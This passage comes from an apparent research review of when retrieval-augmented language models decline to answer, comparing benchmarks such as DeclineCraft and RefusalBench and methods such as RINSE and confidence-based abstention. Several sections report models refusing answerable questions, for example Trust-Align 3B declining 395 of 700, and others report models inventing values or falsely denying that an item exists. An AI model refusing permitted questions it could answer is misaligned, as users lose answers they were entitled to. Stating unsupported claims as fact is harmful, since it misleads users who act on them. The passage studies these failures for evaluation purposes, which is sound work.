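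This makes abstention harder to score. A model that overlooks the April article about Renek is in the same position as one that never received it. If it replies "unanswerable", the reply counts as over-abstention, although it may be reasonable given the evidence the model did pick up. Making the model abstain less would be the wrong remedy, because the problem is in the reading. Step-by-step reasoning helped with that. Using it, Qwen3-8B did about as well on NeoQA with 18 documents as with only the necessary two, though it wrote roughly six times as much text.

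### Splitting the documents by date

Test builders can also use real facts and control which ones the model could have seen. *DeclineCraft* does this with the wiki of the video game Minecraft, whose developers regularly add new items and creatures. The search covers only pages as they stood on March 31, 2025. The test has 300 unanswerable questions about facts from pages created after that date and 700 answerable ones about facts from the older pages.

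One player asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page about it until July 2025. The search returns pages about horses and about leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, which are closely related but don't contain the answer. This question is closer to a real temporal gap than one whose article was deleted, because nobody had to remove anything.

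For each question, the language model Qwen3.5 used old pages to write a short scene from the game, then added a question about a fact from a related page. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, checked that the older pages answered the answerable questions and did not answer the others. The researchers reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand and replaced 21 that were badly formed. They also removed questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would reveal whether a question was answerable. When they hid the names of the items, a simple classifier could barely distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions by their wording.

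Models may have learned facts in training that are newer than the search collection, and several of the 27 models have no published training cutoff. To check for this, the researchers gave all 27 the unanswerable questions without any documents. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model with a cutoff of June 2024, scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data could not have included the new pages, so it must have guessed from how similar items work. No model with an unknown cutoff did better, and the researchers found no evidence that any of them had learned the new facts.

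That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that guesses less often than GPT-OSS could have learned several of the new facts and still score below 19.8%. Checking whether a model did unusually well on particular questions would be a more sensitive test than comparing total scores.

The table shows averages over 40 configurations because the researchers ran 13 of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the last row, a model could request up to two more rounds of searching if it rated the first results insufficient.

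| Documents | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 90.6% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 97.3% | 68.5% |
| Up to three rounds of searching | 46.4% | 97.9% | 69.3% |

A single search improved every measure, including abstention. Joren and colleagues had found that retrieved documents tended to make abstention worse, but here they often helped show that the answer was missing. When a document lists four kinds of horse armor, it is easy to see that copper is not among them, whereas a model without documents can rely only on its memory.

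More searching then undid part of the gain and improved accuracy very little. In one example, a player asked about the types of a creature called the Sulfur Cube, which is newer than the collection. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer. After further searches, it found the Magma Cube page, claimed the two creatures were the same, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes. The extra text may be part of the cause, since 11 models also abstained less after a single search when they received ten passages instead of five.

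Many models denied that the item existed instead of abstaining or making up a value. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and "would provide 0 armor points". The researchers count this as a failure, because missing pages do not prove that something doesn't exist. This rule greatly affects the rankings. After one search, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. If denials counted as abstentions, the figures would be 72.0% and 73.9%.

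Whether denials count as abstentions also affects how harmful reasoning appears. Without documents, step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention by 14 points on average, but more than half of the lost abstentions became denials. When denials are counted as abstentions, the average instead rose by 1.9 points. The strict rule, which excludes denials, seems right for a user who may act on the reply, since "it does not exist" is a false statement about the current game. But the prompt did not include a warning that the game might contain items newer than the model, and adding one might have prevented many of the denials.

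Larger and newer models did not abstain noticeably better. After one search, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning had the best balance, abstaining on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next 80B, which is more than twice as large, abstained on 13.0% of the unanswerable questions. The test did not include the strongest systems of late 2026.

Like any test of real facts, DeclineCraft will become outdated once new models have learned the facts it covers, such as those about copper horse armor. Its builders can then choose a later date and generate new questions, but this brings back the problem of comparing scores over time. The wiki is also tidier than the news, where several outlets report each event and sometimes contradict one another.

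### Which sources may a model use?

These designs reflect a disagreement about what a model should do when it knows an answer that the documents lack. Zhou and colleagues want the model to rely on the context alone. In their view, faithfulness to a text depends on how the model arrives at an answer, so a correct guess from memory is still a failure. NeoQA applies the same rule. DeclineCraft also allows the model to use its own knowledge, and counts abstaining as correct only when neither the documents nor that knowledge supports an answer.

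The choice of rule can change an item's label. The table shows the result of each rule for the July 2022 resignation question and its articles about Cuomo.

| Reply | Documents only, any model | Documents and knowledge, model trained before the resignation | Documents and knowledge, model that learned of it in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Correct | Correct | Over-abstention |
| "Boris Johnson" | Wrong | Wrong, a lucky guess | Correct |
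| "Andrew Cuomo" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Suppose a new model takes an old test with 50 unanswerable items. It answers 40 correctly from its training data and abstains on the other 10. Its accuracy on the unanswerable items is 20% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

The documents-only rule suits systems whose users need to trace every statement to a source, such as a newspaper archive, a tool that extracts facts from contracts, or an assistant that answers from a company's current policies. It is also safer for facts that change, such as the name of Twitter's chief executive. The rule makes testing more practical because each label depends only on the question and the documents, and so stays valid for every model.

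The combined rule suits a general assistant, whose users mostly want the answer. But anyone building a test with it has to find out what each model knows and update the labels for each new model. It is also hard to define what counts as knowing. DeclineCraft keeps questions such as whether a new copper tool accepts an enchantment that works on iron tools. A player would probably guess yes and be right, but DeclineCraft still expects the model to abstain, because a rule for old items need not apply to new ones.

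DeclineCraft tested its questions with a prompt from RefusalBench, another abstention test, that tells models to answer only from the documents provided. Each question came with one retrieved passage. Six open models, some run both with and without reasoning, declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the DeclineCraft prompt, which allows outside knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones.

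Much of this loss comes from the search, which retrieved the passage with the answer for only 46% of the answerable questions. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would therefore have declined up to about half of them, and the documents-only rule would count those refusals as correct.

The same justification does not apply to Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to answer only from retrieved documents. After a normal five-passage search, it declined to answer 395 of the 700 answerable questions. That search found the passage with the answer for 91% of the questions, so at least 330 of the refusals were mistakes under either rule.

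A written reply can satisfy both sides if it separates what is in the articles from what the model learned in training. For example, it could state that the articles do not name the leader, but that according to the model's training data, Boris Johnson resigned that week. A multiple-choice test does not allow such a reply. A test with written answers could count these replies in a separate category, so that readers could calculate scores under either rule.

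## Ways to make models abstain, and what they cost

Trust-Align 3B declined to answer hundreds of questions even though its search had found the answers. Most methods for making models abstain similarly block some good answers along with the unsupported ones. A good method picks out the answers that lack evidence instead of making the model more reluctant to answer anything.

Blocking answers at random gives a baseline. If a program replaces a random tenth of the model's answers with "I don't know", supported and unsupported answers both fall by 10% on average. A useful method has to remove a larger share of unsupported answers than of supported ones. Ideally, it also does better than a simple cutoff on the model's own confidence.

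### Checking the documents first

A system can check whether the documents are sufficient before it asks the language model for an answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* introduces a detector for this, called RINSE, which reads the question and the documents and computes a score. If the score is below a cutoff, the system abstains or searches again. RINSE combines three checks:

- The coverage check splits the question into short overlapping fragments and looks for a document that matches each one.
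- The answer check uses a small reading-comprehension model to look for a phrase that it prefers to its "no answer" option.
- The joint check runs the question and the five best-matching documents through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and measures its hidden state along a direction that separates sufficient from insufficient contexts.

RINSE then puts the three results on a common scale and adds them:

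s = Σ (h − c(n) − μ) / σ

Here h is the score from one check, and c(n) is the part of that score due to the number of documents, n, since larger sets tend to score higher. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of the corrected scores come from the training data.

The researchers trained RINSE on other question sets and tested it on NeoQA's invented news. Each NeoQA question came with both sufficient and insufficient sets of up to 120 articles. The table shows how often each method scored the sufficient set higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

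| Method | What it uses | NeoQA | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | Question and documents | 77.3% | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, asked whether the documents are sufficient | Question and documents | 67.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, asked a similar yes-or-no question | Question and documents | 50.0% | 66.4% |
| P(True) | How likely the model considers its answer to be true | 52.0% | 63.5% |
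| Attribution | Whether any document implies the answer | 51.7% | 64.7% |
| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 50.5% | 56.2% |
| FLARE | The least probable token in the answer | 50.3% | 58.1% |

The last four methods judge a finished answer, and on NeoQA they were barely better than guessing. The researchers found that the model's confidence stayed high for answers that its evidence did not support. In questions like the one about Renek's exposé, a model that ignores the linking fact gives the same answer with or without it, probably with much the same confidence, so a method that looks only at the answer has little basis for detecting that the fact is missing.

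The coverage check can detect that no document matches the part of the question about the exposé. On its own, it scored 79.9% on NeoQA, higher than all three checks used together. The answer check scored only 50.8%, because the remaining articles contain phrases that look like answers.

The poor results may also be due to the model's small size. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the answers for the last four methods, and it scored 50.0% when it judged the documents without writing an answer. A larger model might do better at both tasks.

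RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, is also less impressive than it looks. Luna gave only a yes-or-no label, so many pairs tied, and each tie counted as half. If 40% of pairs tie, a model that gets all the remaining pairs right still scores only 80%. The researchers had also checked RINSE's correction for the number of documents on some NeoQA stories that were separate from the test. When they compared only NeoQA sets with equal numbers of supporting articles, RINSE's score fell to 64.4%, so RINSE partly measures the amount of relevant material.

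A more practical test used RINSE to decide whether each of 12 open models should answer. On their own, the models answered 63.6% of the questions with insufficient evidence, compared with 51.1% with RINSE. For questions with sufficient evidence, the rate fell from 86.1% to 78.3%. RINSE therefore did better than random blocking, but it still let most of the unsupported answers through.

### Combining the evidence with the model's confidence

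Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because models sometimes answer correctly from memory or partial evidence. Joren and colleagues therefore use two signals, whether the context is sufficient and how confident the model is in its answer. To measure confidence, they asked closed models such as Gemini for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge repeatedly whether the answer was correct.

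A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, combines the signals:

log(P(wrong) / P(right)) = a − b · confidence − d · sufficient

The last variable is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 otherwise. Fitting the formula to examples sets a, b and d. The system answers if the estimated risk of an error is below a limit its builders choose.

The sufficiency label changes how confident the model has to be to answer. Suppose b is 5, d is 1, and the builders' limit requires 80% confidence when the context is insufficient. When the context is sufficient, the requirement drops by d/b (0.2, or 20 percentage points) to 60%. If d is 0, the system relies on confidence alone.

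Joren and colleagues report that the method raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10%, compared with using confidence alone to answer the same share of questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5% when the model answered about 70% of questions. If these figures are percentage points, a system that answers 350 of 500 questions would give about 17 more correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones.

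The gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B on the same questions, but only at the most accurate settings. On Musique, where Gemma answered 18.4% of the questions correctly, the fitted value of d was 0 and there was no gain. Part of the problem may have been the sufficiency labels, which came from FLAMe. It processed the context in chunks and labeled the whole context sufficient if any one chunk was. On multi-step questions, this rule can miss an answer whose facts are in different chunks.

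This is good evidence of better selection, because confidence alone is a much stronger baseline than random blocking. But Joren and colleagues count any correct answer as a success, even one from memory, so the gain might differ under the documents-only rule.

### Training on "I don't know"

Another approach is to train the model on examples in which the correct reply is "I don't know". Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B, a small open model, using 2,000 questions with retrieved documents for each dataset. In one version, all the examples kept their original answers. In two others, "I don't know" replaced 400 of the answers, chosen at random in one version and only from examples with insufficient context in the other.

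| Training | Musique: correct | Musique: abstained | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 46.6% | 9.2% |
| Original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 43.4% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for 400 random examples | 23.0% | 1.2% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| "I don't know" for 400 examples with insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 41.2% | 2.0% |

The models trained to say "I don't know" abstained less than the untrained model and also gave fewer correct answers. Training on the original answers alone eliminated abstention, so the new examples did have some effect.

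The training data may explain the failure. About 56% of the HotpotQA contexts, or roughly 1,100 of the 2,000 examples, were insufficient. Only 400 of these taught the model to abstain, and the other 700 or so taught it to answer without enough evidence. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever version of each model gave the most correct answers, which favors models that rarely abstain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, though it shows that adding some refusals to the training data is not enough.

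Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* describes two such methods, TruthRL and GRACE, whose rewards distinguish correct answers, made-up answers and abstentions. If a correct answer scores 1, a made-up answer −1 and an abstention 0, as in penalty scoring, the model scores best on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever the documents contain.

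Such a reward trains a model to recognize which questions it can answer from memory, not to judge the evidence. The difference matters most for facts that change. GRACE partly avoids this problem by also rewarding the model for judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

Gu and colleagues' results show that the reward can make a large difference, though mostly on questions without retrieved documents. Later training for other purposes can weaken what the model has learned, and users of a closed model usually can't choose its reward.

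### What a different search does

Changing the search can affect abstention even if the language model stays the same. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 combinations of search components with GPT-4o. Its framework, UAEval4RAG, generates six types of unanswerable requests for any collection of documents. For one type, it takes topics from the collection, finds recent news about them, and generates questions that the news answers but the collection does not. The other five types are vague requests, nonsensical requests, unsafe requests, requests with a false premise, and requests for something the system can't produce, such as a photo.

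The table shows three of the combinations for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. An embedding model produces the vectors that the search compares. A reply to an unanswerable request is acceptable if it handles the problem properly, for example by declining or correcting a false premise.

| Embedding model | Reranker | Correct on answerable questions | Acceptable on unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
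| OpenAI | None | 88.4% | 49.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.6% | 54.3% |
| Cohere | None | 88.0% | 54.8% |

Adding the GPT-4o reranker lowered the score on answerable questions by 10.8 points and raised the score on unanswerable ones by 5.3. Switching to Cohere's embedding model raised the unanswerable score slightly more and barely lowered the answerable score. On MuSiQue, the Cohere model improved both scores, from 43.6% to 46.6% and from 56.8% to 63.3%, while the GPT-4o reranker again raised one and lowered the other.

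Peng and colleagues combine the two figures into one score, weighting correct answers at 0.7 and acceptable replies at 0.3. The reranker lowers this score from 76.6% to 70.6%, and would raise it only if acceptable replies had a weight above about 0.67. No combination was best on both datasets, so builders have to test the search on their own documents.

These results are better evidence about unanswerable requests in general than about failed news searches. The acceptable rate is an average across all six types of request, and Peng and colleagues do not show separately how the search affected the news questions. In a related test with one type of search, GPT-4o already handled 81% to 85% of the news questions acceptably, but only 32% to 42% of the requests for things such as photos. Much of the change could therefore come from requests that have little to do with missing evidence.

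### Declining questions the model could answer

Irrelevant documents can also make a model abstain too often. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues give the example of a model asked when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. The model can give the correct date, February 20, without retrieved documents, but it replies "I don't know" when given a passage about a bobsleigh event on February 14.

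They first asked models questions repeatedly without documents to find out which answers they knew. They then added ten irrelevant documents to each question and also tried two kinds of training:

- R-tuning teaches a model to decline questions that it previously got wrong, without showing it any documents.
- In-context fine-tuning includes documents in the training examples. In the version shown here, all of them are irrelevant, so the model learns to answer if it knows the answer and to decline otherwise.

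The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with counts calculated from the published rates. Those rates fit a set of 300 questions, the size of RGB's Chinese half. The model could answer 152 of the questions correctly.

| Training | Declined, answer known (of 152) | Declined, answer not known (of 148) | Wrong answers (of 300) | Correct answers when one of the ten documents was relevant (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
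| None | 54 | 55 | 159 | 259 |
| R-tuning | 103 | 112 | 60 | 238 |
| In-context fine-tuning | 41 | 86 | 73 | 193 |

Without documents, the untrained model declined none of the 152 questions it could answer from memory. With irrelevant documents, it declined 36% of these and 37% of the others, so its refusals barely depended on whether it could answer from memory. R-tuning made it decline far more questions in both groups. In-context fine-tuning made it distinguish the two groups much better but made it worse at using a relevant document. When one of the ten documents was relevant, it gave 66 fewer correct answers than the untrained model.

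Zhou, Huang and colleagues conclude that R-tuning makes over-abstention worse and in-context fine-tuning reduces it. This holds for a general assistant that may answer from memory, but R-tuning does better if the system may use only its documents. Such a system should decline all 300 questions when every document is irrelevant. The R-tuned model declined 215, the in-context fine-tuned model 127, and the untrained model 109. The R-tuned model also gave more correct answers than the in-context fine-tuned model when a relevant document was present.

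They also developed a method that needs no further training. It measures the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to estimate whether the model can answer correctly from memory. If so, the system can give that answer. Otherwise, it abstains when the uncertainty is too high. Compared with an ordinary confidence cutoff, the method reduced over-abstention from 46.2% to 17.6% and raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 72.9% on the model with in-context fine-tuning. All the documents in this test were irrelevant, which favors a method that can ignore them.

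### Cautious models and discerning ones

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on questions with deliberate flaws. They started with questions that leading models answered correctly, then had other language models alter the questions or their documents. One alteration changed "the East India Company" to "the company" and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so that the question could refer to either. Other alterations removed necessary information, added a contradiction or introduced a false premise.

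The mildest alterations left the question answerable. With stronger ones, the model had to decline to answer and give the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on items with a single passage, meeting both requirements 73.0% of the time. On items with several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.1%.

These scores understate how often the models abstained, because the models often declined to answer but gave the wrong reason. The items with missing information most closely resemble a failed news search. On average, the models answered 11.5% of these items when given one passage and 56.9% when given several documents. News searches usually return several articles, so the second figure is more relevant, although all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

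GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable single-passage items, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. It would probably decline fewer ordinary questions, since even the answerable items contained a small flaw. The models that answered fewer unanswerable items tended to decline more answerable ones (correlation −0.78), so the models differed largely in how cautious they were.

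Training had some effect on abstention. Muhamed and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, at four sizes. One was trained to imitate good replies, and the other was also trained on pairs of better and worse replies, a method called direct preference optimization. The second version declined correctly, with the right reason, 2.8 points more often on average and answered correctly 10.2 points more often. Greater caution alone would not explain both gains, but even the largest OLMo model declined correctly only 19.3% of the time. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length improved its refusals by less than one point.

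### One more example in the prompt

In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) gave 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 614 questions about radiology reports. Physicians had written the questions without seeing the reports, so the 154 unanswerable ones arose naturally, as they do when a search fails. With no examples in the prompt, the models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of the unanswerable questions.

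Sinha and McDonald then put two answerable examples in the prompt, and finally added an unanswerable one. It asked about gallbladder stones, but the report described a stone in the bile duct after the gallbladder had been removed. Across all the models, adding this example eliminated 73 answers to unanswerable questions but produced 18 new answers to such questions. It also led the models to decline 272 answerable questions they had answered before.

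If the models had become better at choosing when to abstain, they would mostly have withdrawn their worst answers. Sinha and McDonald checked this with an F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The withdrawn answers averaged 0.701, and the answers the models kept averaged 0.745. This difference could be due to chance, although the models may have been modestly selective. About three quarters of the withdrawn answers scored at least 0.5, so the models withdrew roughly three reasonably good answers for every false one.

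One model, Llama 4 Scout, accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55 false answers. Only seven of the 13 models gave fewer false answers, but 12 declined more answerable questions. The study tested only one unanswerable example, so a different one might work better.

Sinha and McDonald had more success with a vote. They kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. They chose that threshold using half of the reports and tested it on the other half. Without any examples in the prompt, the vote lowered the rate of false answers by 4.0 points and raised over-abstention by 1.0. For an average model, that is about six fewer false answers and five more needless refusals, compared with about four fewer and 17 more with the unanswerable example. The vote helped weaker models most, but it requires running 13 models on every question.

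### Better choices or just more refusals

Several methods can be compared by the share of unwanted answers each one removed and the share of wanted answers it lost. Blocking answers at random would make the two shares equal. The studies define wanted and unwanted answers somewhat differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Change | Unwanted answers removed | Wanted answers lost |
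|---|---|---|
| RINSE in front of 12 open models | 20% | 9% |
| Vote among 13 models | 23% | 1% |
| Unanswerable example in the prompt | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o reranker, TriviaQA | 10% | 12% |
| Cohere embeddings in place of OpenAI's, TriviaQA | 11% | 0.5% |

The reranker did no better than random blocking. The unanswerable example did better, but simply requiring a model to be more confident before it answers would probably beat random blocking too, because answers to unanswerable questions are likely less certain to begin with. The evidence for RINSE has the same limitation, because RINSE was not compared with a confidence cutoff in this test.

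Joren and colleagues did make that comparison, so their method has the best evidence of improving the choice between answering and abstaining. The vote among models is also promising because it removed many false answers with very little downside. Both methods use information that the model's own confidence leaves out, which is probably why they work. Training can have a similar effect if the examples teach the model when to answer as well as when to decline, but the in-context fine-tuning results show that a model can get worse at reading as it gets better at declining.
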